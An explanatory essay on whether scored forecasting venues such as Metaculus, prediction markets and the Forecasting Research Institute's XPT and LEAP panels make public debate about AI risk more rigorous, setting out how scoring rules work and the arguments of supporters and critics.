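# Can scored forecasting improve public debate about AI risk?

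## How forecasting venues work

A forecasting venue is a website, market, tournament or expert panel where people put probabilities on future events and the organisers later check those probabilities against what happened. Weather services have scored their own forecasts this way since the middle of the twentieth century. In recent years, forecasters have used the method to estimate how soon AI systems will reach a given level of skill, how quickly businesses will adopt them, and how likely they are to cause great harm, including human extinction.

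Most public debate about AI risk doesn't include numbers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez wonders what people mean when they call AI risk high. They could mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%. Two people who both call the risk high may therefore differ more than two who think they disagree. Supporters of scored forecasting believe that probabilities backed by a track record would make the debate more precise and its participants more accountable. Critics answer that a small, self-selected crowd supplies the numbers, that nobody can score the most important claims in time to learn from them, and that few decision-makers look at the results.

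### Kinds of venue

On an open platform, anyone can register, give a probability on any live question and change it as news arrives. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs one with thousands of active forecasters. It combines their answers into a time-weighted median, the Community Prediction. It also computes a second combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better past results and moves the probability away from 50% to correct for common biases. Forecasters compete for points and small prizes. Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 for its autumn tournament, which has new topical questions each week. Some entrants are now AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20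 points.

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two major prediction markets, bet real money. They buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 40% expects to profit by buying at 40 cents, and such purchases push the price up until it roughly matches what traders collectively believe. The price therefore serves as the market's forecast, and profit or loss takes the place of a score. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counted $2.7 billion of trading on that year's American elections. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) put Kalshi's total trading for the third quarter at about $142 billion. Nearly half of that total went on parlays, which bundle several outcomes into a single bet.

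Manifold works much like these markets but uses play money. Users write the questions and usually settle them too. This makes it easy to ask about narrow or unusual topics, but it also means the recorded answer depends on how careful one person is.

In a closed venue, the organisers choose who takes part. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for a few months in 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and repeatedly surveys the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised both of these closed venues. Karger, an economist, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

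### One claim, from wording to score

The claim that AI will soon match the best young mathematicians can't be scored, because "soon", "match" and "best" are too vague. A natural way to make it precise is to ask about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known figures in the AI risk debate, had publicly made different predictions about how AI would do at the Olympiad by 2025. Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of that exchange. Christiano had given one version of the claim a 4% chance after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

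The hard part of setting up a forecasting question is wording it. Before anyone forecasts, a venue needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question comes out. For a "yes", Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, under the same time limits as the human contestants, with reliable publications reporting the result within a month of the contest. The AI could work in ordinary mathematical prose or in the formal language that proof-checking software reads. Anything else counted as a "no". Each condition prevents a later dispute. The time limit, for example, rules out a system that needs days for problems that contestants must finish in hours.

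Changing one word can produce a different question. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same contest and the same medal, but only an AI whose code is public counts. One estimate from its 296 forecasters was 15 August 2026, more than a year after a closed system did it. Good criteria also don't settle what a result means. A commenter under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* objected that the models had probably been trained on very similar problems. That may matter a good deal to someone worried about AI, but it doesn't affect how the question resolves, partly because leaving such things out keeps the criteria clear enough for everyone to check.

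Claims about dangerous capabilities go through the same steps. OpenAI used to grade its models from Low to Critical in four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Metaculus turned the concern about these weapons into a question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), on whether OpenAI would report a CBRN grade of High or above, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. Nine people answered, with a combined forecast of 40%. But according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI replaced its original grading framework in April 2025, so the question depended on a scale that the company had since revised.

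Once the wording is fixed, people give their forecasts and the venue combines them, usually by taking the median, which is the middle forecast when they are ranked. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3% and the average is just over 14%, so one outlier cannot move the median far. Pooling also helps accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the XPT questions whose answers are now known, the medians beat the typical individual participant by roughly one standard deviation.

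XPT participants forecast the year in which an AI would win Olympiad gold. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%. The domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, had given it 8.6%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved "yes" for the mathematics contest.

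The last step is the score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast made with complete certainty that turns out wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84, both very poor results. If no AI had won gold by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

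### Why honesty pays

A score is only useful if people cannot improve it by stating a probability they do not believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table gives the Brier score for several probabilities the forecaster might state, and the average score to expect for each if the 70% belief is right.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
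|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Saying 90% looks bold, and seven times in ten it earns a better score than an honest 70%. The other three times cost so much that, on average, the forecaster would do no worse by shrugging and saying 50%. This holds in general. If someone believes the probability is q and says p, the expected score is

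q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

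Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithmic Baseline score, in which higher is better. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 50% earns 0, the best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. The rule is designed to penalise confident errors heavily. A forecast of 2.3% on the Olympiad result would have earned about −444.

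Scoring rules are designed for forecasters who want the best average score. If only first place wins a prize, forecasters have a reason to take risks, because reckless forecasts may come first by luck while careful ones finish tenth. Organisers therefore have to design prizes as carefully as scoring rules.

You can't learn much about a forecaster from a single score. Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, and the Olympiad might have been that one case. Over many questions, a forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, the things they give 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose half of a hundred questions turn out "yes". Someone who answers 50% to every question has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who sorts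 them into fifty at 80% and fifty at 20%, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.16. Only the second forecaster's answers separate the likelier events from the less likely ones, and the Brier score, unlike calibration alone, reflects that difference.

### Where superforecasters came from

The word "superforecaster" comes from a series of forecasting tournaments on world affairs that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded in the early 2010s. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83% of the team's thousands of online volunteers were men, 74% were US citizens, and 57% had postgraduate training. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters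 and put them in teams together for the following year.

For two years running, the scores of the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, did not slide back towards the average, which they should have done if these forecasters had merely been lucky. Their pooled forecasts were also more accurate than everyone else's. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters in aggregate, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters.

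The record covers a narrower range of questions than the name suggests. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the questions were about things like who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in some country, with answers within a year or two. He also said that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. Questions about human extinction are very different from these.

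### XPT and LEAP

FRI built XPT for those questions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Williams, writing with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, another FRI summary, mistakenly swaps the two figures. The experts by field add up to 80 (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate). Participants could earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much they took part and how accurate they were.

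Karger says that the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Each tournament participant received about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The organisers distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which they defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked for the probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions that might bear on the long-run risks, such as how much would be spent on the largest AI experiments.

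The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Then superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups, and participants could argue and revise again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could change its own. At each stage, participants gave reasons as well as numbers. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points on which its members still disagreed. The written record is more than five million words long. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

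Forecasters were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasion, meaning written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Accuracy was hard to reward on the long-run questions, because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicts what another group of capable forecasters will say, and scores better the closer that prediction is. The reasoning is that if the groups cannot confer, the best guess at the other group's answer is whatever careful thought about the question leads to. The method is ingenious, but it measures agreement among forecasters, who could all be wrong.

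LEAP surveys its panel in less depth but repeatedly, with a new wave of questions about once a month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has about 340 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, some of them from the original IARPA tournament, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI separately surveys 1,400 members of the public and weights their answers to match the US population. Some questions build on earlier ones. For example, the researchers once asked panellists to list AI's mental shortcomings, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave.

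LEAP returns to the same people to see how their opinions change. Karger's model for it is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment in America since the 1960s. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave, the first to repeat a question from the opening wave. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth, which came closest to XPT's subject. Its questions covered the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, as well as smaller harms and losses from cybercrime.

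### Four tests

A forecasting venue with clear rules, honest scores and well-chosen participants can still have no effect on the wider debate about AI. Whether it makes that debate more rigorous depends on four tests.

- Do claims become checkable? People who disagree about AI risk would have to accept the same wording, and the same evidence as settling it, before they know the answer. The Olympiad question shows that this can work for a skill. An extinction question can have excellent wording and still never produce a score that anyone is alive to read.

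- Do records separate good judges from bad? That takes enough resolved questions for skill to stand out from luck, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. It also takes some reason to think that skill on those questions carries over to the ones people are actually arguing about.

- Do people revise their views, whether because a forecast failed or because an opponent had the better argument? XPT paid people to persuade each other, and even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side moved the other much.

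- Do outsiders use the results? Officials, journalists, company boards and campaigners would have to look at the forecasts and sometimes act or argue differently because of them.

A venue can pass any combination of these tests, and some combinations are worse than others. For example, officials might begin to quote a panel's median forecast of AI catastrophe before anyone had shown that the panel's track record is relevant to predicting catastrophe. The forecast would then have reached decision-makers, but it would be a guess that looked precise.

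## The case that scoring improves the debate

The idea of scoring experts is older than the current debate about AI. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean. He collected about 29,000 forecasts from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. In 2005 he reported that the specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), he had to promise the wary specialists anonymity to get them to take part.

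Since then, supporters have made four arguments for bringing scored forecasts into public debate. They concern accountability, a shared starting point, the comparison of rival schools and the exposure of hidden disagreement. Each rests on its own assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Accountability

Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, so no outcome can prove the speaker wrong. Experts also like the phrase "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock puts at 20% to 80% in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Even when a forecast has obviously failed, a commentator can say that the event almost happened or will happen later.

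Claims about AI have the same problem. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the expert panel, quotes Elon Musk, who led the AI company xAI, writing in December 2024 that AI was "increasingly likely" to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The claim gives a date but no probability, and even a rise from 5% to 10% would be "increasingly likely". Musk also didn't say how to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's. When the year ended, his admirers could point to AI's abilities in mathematics, and his critics could point to the ordinary tasks it still got wrong.

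Tetlock and Scoblic argue in *The Power of Precise Predictions* that vague predictions also encourage overconfidence and more extreme predictions, because a prediction nobody can disprove carries no risk to the speaker's reputation. Exaggeration can be rewarded even when the outcome is clear. In a discussion led by Tetlock (*Edge Master Class 2015*), the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%.

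Scoring is supposed to remove the reward for overstating confidence, though how far it does so depends on the rule. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 95% but says 100% expects a penalty of 0.050 instead of 0.0475, a difference too small to deter much. A logarithmic rule like Metaculus's is much harsher on a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong, a kind of penalty Tetlock called capital punishment.

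Scoring makes forecasters accountable in a way that merely stating a number does not. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. A forecasting venue prevents this by recording every forecast in advance and counting the failures too. The "P(doom)" (probability of doom) figures that AI researchers now exchange are not recorded and scored this way. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. His forecast has a deadline, but Harford notes that waiting for it to pass is not a wholly satisfactory way to deal with a risk of human extinction.

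Tetlock and Scoblic proposed replacing big claims with smaller ones. Their example was the nuclear deal with Iran, which supporters said would "underscore" American leadership and opponents said would destabilise the region. According to *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization*, they wanted both camps to forecast, among other things, whether Iran would export or dilute its low-enriched uranium above 300 kilograms by an agreed date. They admitted that such questions do not fully capture whether the deal makes anyone safer.

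If one camp's forecasts are repeatedly more accurate, the other has to admit its mistakes or play them down, and playing them down gets harder with each round. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest "reputational bets", in which rival camps agree before the results are in how much confidence each will give up if it loses. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) made the case for tournaments in *Science*, in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*. Tetlock and Mellers also hope that competing makes partisans more moderate, but that is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

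Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that 888,328 geopolitical forecasts became consistently less accurate when rounded into the sort of categories that intelligence analysts express in words. This is evidence against the common objection that a number like 63% adds arbitrary detail to a hunch. Suppose a forecaster rightly gives one event 60% and another 90%, and an editor turns both into "likely", which readers take to mean 75%. The expected Brier score gets worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, on each. However, these forecasters had real information about world affairs, and people guessing about AI in 2100 may have much less to go on.

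For accountability to work, the big claims about AI need near-term versions that both sides accept as relevant, the people making those claims must agree to be scored, and an audience must care about the result. Tetlock himself doubts that prominent people, whose claims most need checking, will volunteer. He says a famous expert competing against unknowns can at best tie, and more often risks losing status.

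### A shared starting point

Karger's argument requires less of the participants. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, he told Rodriguez and Harris, but rarely give the figure they are starting from. Before XPT, many people relied on a table in *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates for every kind of existential risk, including some outside his field. Karger wanted a published set of probabilities from many experts and proven forecasters. Both groups might be wrong, but a reader could at least say "I am much less worried than these people" and then explain why.

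XPT's figures for human extinction by 2100 show how this can help. In the table, the experts in the first row come from all fields, and those in the AI and nuclear rows specialize in the risk that row covers.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

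The experts and the superforecasters nearly agree about natural events (last row), where they can draw on the historical record, but they differ by a factor of about eight on AI. This counts against the idea that people who study disasters are simply gloomier, or worse at handling tiny probabilities. Someone who wants to settle the dispute can focus on what the experts believe about AI that the superforecasters don't.

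Much of this benefit comes from common definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts two estimates. It attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance by 2100. The estimates cover different events, but readers can still compare them because both events are defined. Extinction would also meet the experts' threshold, so Amodei's probability for their question must be at least 25%, five times their figure for 2100.

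But a published number can also mislead many people at once. The institute first reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. A predicted vote share is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording. Outsiders could check the institute's description because the exact question was public, which they cannot do with a figure somebody mentions in an interview.

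The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which Karger takes as a model, is a fair comparison for tracking how opinion moves, but economists can check their inflation forecasts against the published rate. Nothing similar will correct an estimate of extinction by 2100, and Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. There is also more than one reference point, because the institute now runs a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A politician could quote whichever number supports their position. The argument therefore depends on readers treating these numbers as a record of informed opinion and not as a measurement.

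### Comparing schools of thought

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute and so has a stake in the answer, argued in 2026 that forecasting research is among the best tools for working out whom to believe about AI. People in AI-safety circles tend to expect AI to transform the world within years, and they choose careers and direct money accordingly. More typical experts expect slower change, and governments listen to economists on what AI will do to jobs. At most one of these views can be right about the next few years. If members of each group record their expectations now, the rest of us will later have some basis for deciding which group to trust.

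The jobs dispute shows what such a test would look like. *Introducing LEAP* compares Amodei's May 2025 remark that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years with the median expert's forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, rather than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend. Both views are unlikely to look accurate in 2030. But Amodei said "could", and nobody can score his claim until he gives it a probability.

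Another question can already be scored. In 2025, LEAP panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems by then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert forecast of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof. Against that result, a forecast of 81% earns a Brier score of about 0.04, and a forecast of 30% earns 0.49.

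This is the kind of separation Rosenberg wants, but early scores can be biased. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" in any year before then but "no" only at the end. A scoreboard drawn up in 2026 will therefore contain the early successes of people who expect rapid progress and few of their failures. Organisers can avoid this bias by comparing forecasters only on questions whose deadlines have passed.

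Surveying the same panel repeatedly may help researchers tell real learning from noise and see which experts adjust best to new evidence, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. A single contest cannot provide this information. An expert who was wrong at first but updated quickly may be a better guide than one who guessed well and never reconsidered.

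Scoring can compare rival schools of thought only if the forecasters include members of each, however, and profession is a poor way to find them. When the institute compared LEAP's four professional groups, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. Rosenberg says that surprisingly few of the institute's experts expect the kind of transformation that company leaders and safety researchers talk about. He plans to recruit more people who do, because the schools can't be properly compared without them. Members of rival schools must also make different predictions about the near future, since two people can expect the same benchmark scores in 2028 and still disagree completely about whether humanity will survive the century.

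A good forecasting record in other fields may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If that ranking is right, a good record on elections and oil prices did not make someone a good judge of AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there, though he adds that some experts dispute this. Supporters of scoring count it as a success that comparing groups can reveal such a problem. The comparison does not show whether the people who were right about benchmarks will be right about catastrophe.

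### Transparency

James Newport, a former British Treasury adviser who runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, thinks his colleagues worry too much about accuracy, because no minister cares whether one forecaster is two percentage points better than another. He thinks the benefit comes when two people in the same room write down their probabilities and find that they are 40 points apart. Before that, both may have said "likely" or "could" and moved on without noticing that they disagreed.

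Two officials might agree that a new AI system poses "a serious risk" of helping criminals carry out a major cyberattack, but when asked for numbers, one says 45% and the other 5%. They then split the question in two. Both think there is a 50% chance that the system is capable enough, but the first gives the company's safeguards a 90% chance of failing and the second gives them 10%. So they disagree only about the safeguards, which they can investigate, perhaps by commissioning a test. Newport counts a better-reasoned memo as a victory even when its final advice is unchanged.

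Unlike the other arguments, this one does not require waiting for events, and it could apply to extinction as easily as to elections. Neither official has to be a good forecaster, but they do have to disagree about facts rather than values. If the first official minds cyberattacks more than the second, comparing probabilities will not reveal that. Both may say 20% and still want opposite policies.

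The argument also supports scoring less than it seems to, because the two officials benefit from having to state a number and would benefit just as much if nobody ever scored it. Scoring still helps in one way, by discouraging exaggeration. An official who wants tougher rules can say 60% while believing 20%, hoping to pull the meeting's compromise upwards. The official would lose points on average for doing this in a tournament, but faces no such penalty in a meeting that keeps no record.

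## The case that it does not

Critics mostly object to what happens after forecasters write down a number and a date, but they disagree about what that is. Some forecasters and donors think very little happens, because a small community is playing a game it has mistaken for public service. Two computer scientists at Princeton think probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses that governments should ignore. Some people who fear AI think the published probabilities are too low and encourage everyone else to relax.

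### A subculture's hobby

Donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, have paid for much of the work of FRI, Metaculus and Manifold. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus urged these donors to stop. He was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year and has won a five-figure sum on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people came to think forecasting useful.

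Marcus puts the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, and argues that the money should have produced identifiable results by now. The movement's malaria charity has saved about 200,000 lives, and its campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. He knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Donors sometimes defend risky grants by arguing that one huge success will make up for many failures. Marcus accepts this principle, but says it also obliges them to stop when the success doesn't come.

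Marcus compares forecasting enthusiasts to people who own a blockchain and look for a problem it might solve. He thinks that if forecasts were so valuable, donors would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions, or subsidise markets on them. Instead, donors have funded platforms, tournaments and software, including a programming language. He attributes this to forecasting being a very good game, like the board games he plays without claiming that they help anybody. Players get to be right when others are wrong, and someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that the world now knows a little more.

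Some of Marcus's accounting was wrong. A commenter from the Swift Centre, Newport's organisation, pointed out that it had never received the millions Marcus attributed to it and earned most of its income from clients. Marcus accepted the correction and explained that he had added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets, so the $100 million is only a rough total. But the commenter agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, and said that most of it had gone to platforms and research while hardly anyone had paid for helping officials use forecasts.

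A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, also sympathised with Marcus but thought it too early to judge. Almost everyone the researcher had interviewed about a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank saw the forecasts as a by-product of writing good questions and bringing disagreements into the open. Newport makes a similar argument, which suggests that Marcus may be looking for the benefit in the wrong place.

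The fullest defence is Rosenberg's (2026) *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*. He argues that FRI should be compared with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, or a policy think tank such as GovAI, rather than with malaria nets. Their benefits are spread thinly across many readers and are hard to count. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions on AI policy, and he thinks a very small share of that should go towards clearer beliefs about what AI will do.

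The comparison is fair, but it only spares FRI from being compared with malaria nets. A donor must still choose between FRI and the think tank. Marcus replied that measuring diffuse benefits is difficult but possible. Our World in Data can count how often people look up and cite its work, and FRI could estimate how much money a decision moved and how much its forecasts raised the chance of that decision. Rosenberg concedes that evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him, and FRI now sets itself targets for prominent citations. A citation shows that a writer found the number useful for an article, but it doesn't show that the number improved a decision.

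Rosenberg also says that FRI's most important work is confidential. He says it has informed AI companies' scaling policies, the rules by which a company decides what precautions a more capable model requires, and that FRI has advised senior American national security officials. Marcus offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the evidence. Another commenter objected that FRI would also have to show that its influence was good. Rosenberg agreed, and said he had mostly shared the details with FRI's funders so that they could judge. Outsiders can't assess the evidence without seeing it, so they have little reason to count these cases for either side.

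In one public case, forecasts helped bring about a decision. XPT's participants expected AI systems to reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. Their forecasts also suggested that progress on those tests would do little to settle the larger disagreements about AI. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, later invited researchers to propose better benchmarks. It cited XPT in the invitation and told FRI that the tournament had played a part. But Coefficient Giving already funded forecasting, so the case does little to refute the charge that forecasting stays within one community.

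Rosenberg's other examples of influential forecasts include *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, and Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. Both have affected careers and arguments. But neither came from a tournament or market that scored its participants, so their influence is evidence of public interest in forecasts, not of the value of scoring them.

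Commenters on Marcus's post reported that Coefficient Giving had recently closed its Forecasting Fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025. This only partly gives Marcus what he wanted, because the funder can still support forecasting through its other programmes, where the grants will compete with other kinds of work. He expects at least $5 million in such grants in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program Forecasting*, which announced the funder's forecasting programme, had endorsed a view common among effective altruists, that their movement greatly overrates forecasting as a cause while the rest of the world greatly underrates it. If that is correct, Marcus could be wrong about the method even if he is right about the grants.

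### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) first argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that the people who lose by the policy must be able to follow it. A tipster who gives odds on a horse race has no such duty. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which would harm companies and users now in order to avert a speculative harm later. They do not object to academics or companies forecasting extinction for their own purposes.

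A forecaster could try to justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, they argue, and none of them works for AI extinction.

**Past frequencies.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers are similar takes judgment, but another sensible choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. World affairs are harder to forecast this way. No country had ever left the euro when forecasters considered a Greek exit, but Tetlock argued that they could still learn from failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such reasoning has worked in geopolitics. For AI extinction, people have suggested learning from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. None of these helps with the main uncertainties,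 which are whether companies will build a superintelligent system and whether they will lose control of it.

With a reliable model of what causes an event, people can calculate its probability without having seen it happen. For asteroids, scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use nuclear test data to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI starts by assuming that a human-level system needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much less reliable than the physics of asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

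The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor examine this using XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might produce. For example, participants suggested that an AI might kill everyone by accident when it cools the planet to make computers run better, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make these estimates reliable, partly because no realistic number of scored forecasts would reveal that someone habitually exaggerates one-in-a-million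 risks.

Critics suspect that the estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may push the estimates up further. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the value the forecaster considers most likely. This part of the argument is weak, though, because a government weighing risks against costs needs the average.

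Narayanan and Kapoor care how large the estimated risk is because governments might act on it. A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a government that took that figure seriously might think it justified halting AI development. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They do see a use for forecasts of nearer and less unusual developments, such as AI's effect on jobs.

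Skeptics also worry about XPT's effect on later forecasts. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and XPT's published medians are now an obvious starting point. Future estimates could therefore converge even if nobody has learned anything new.

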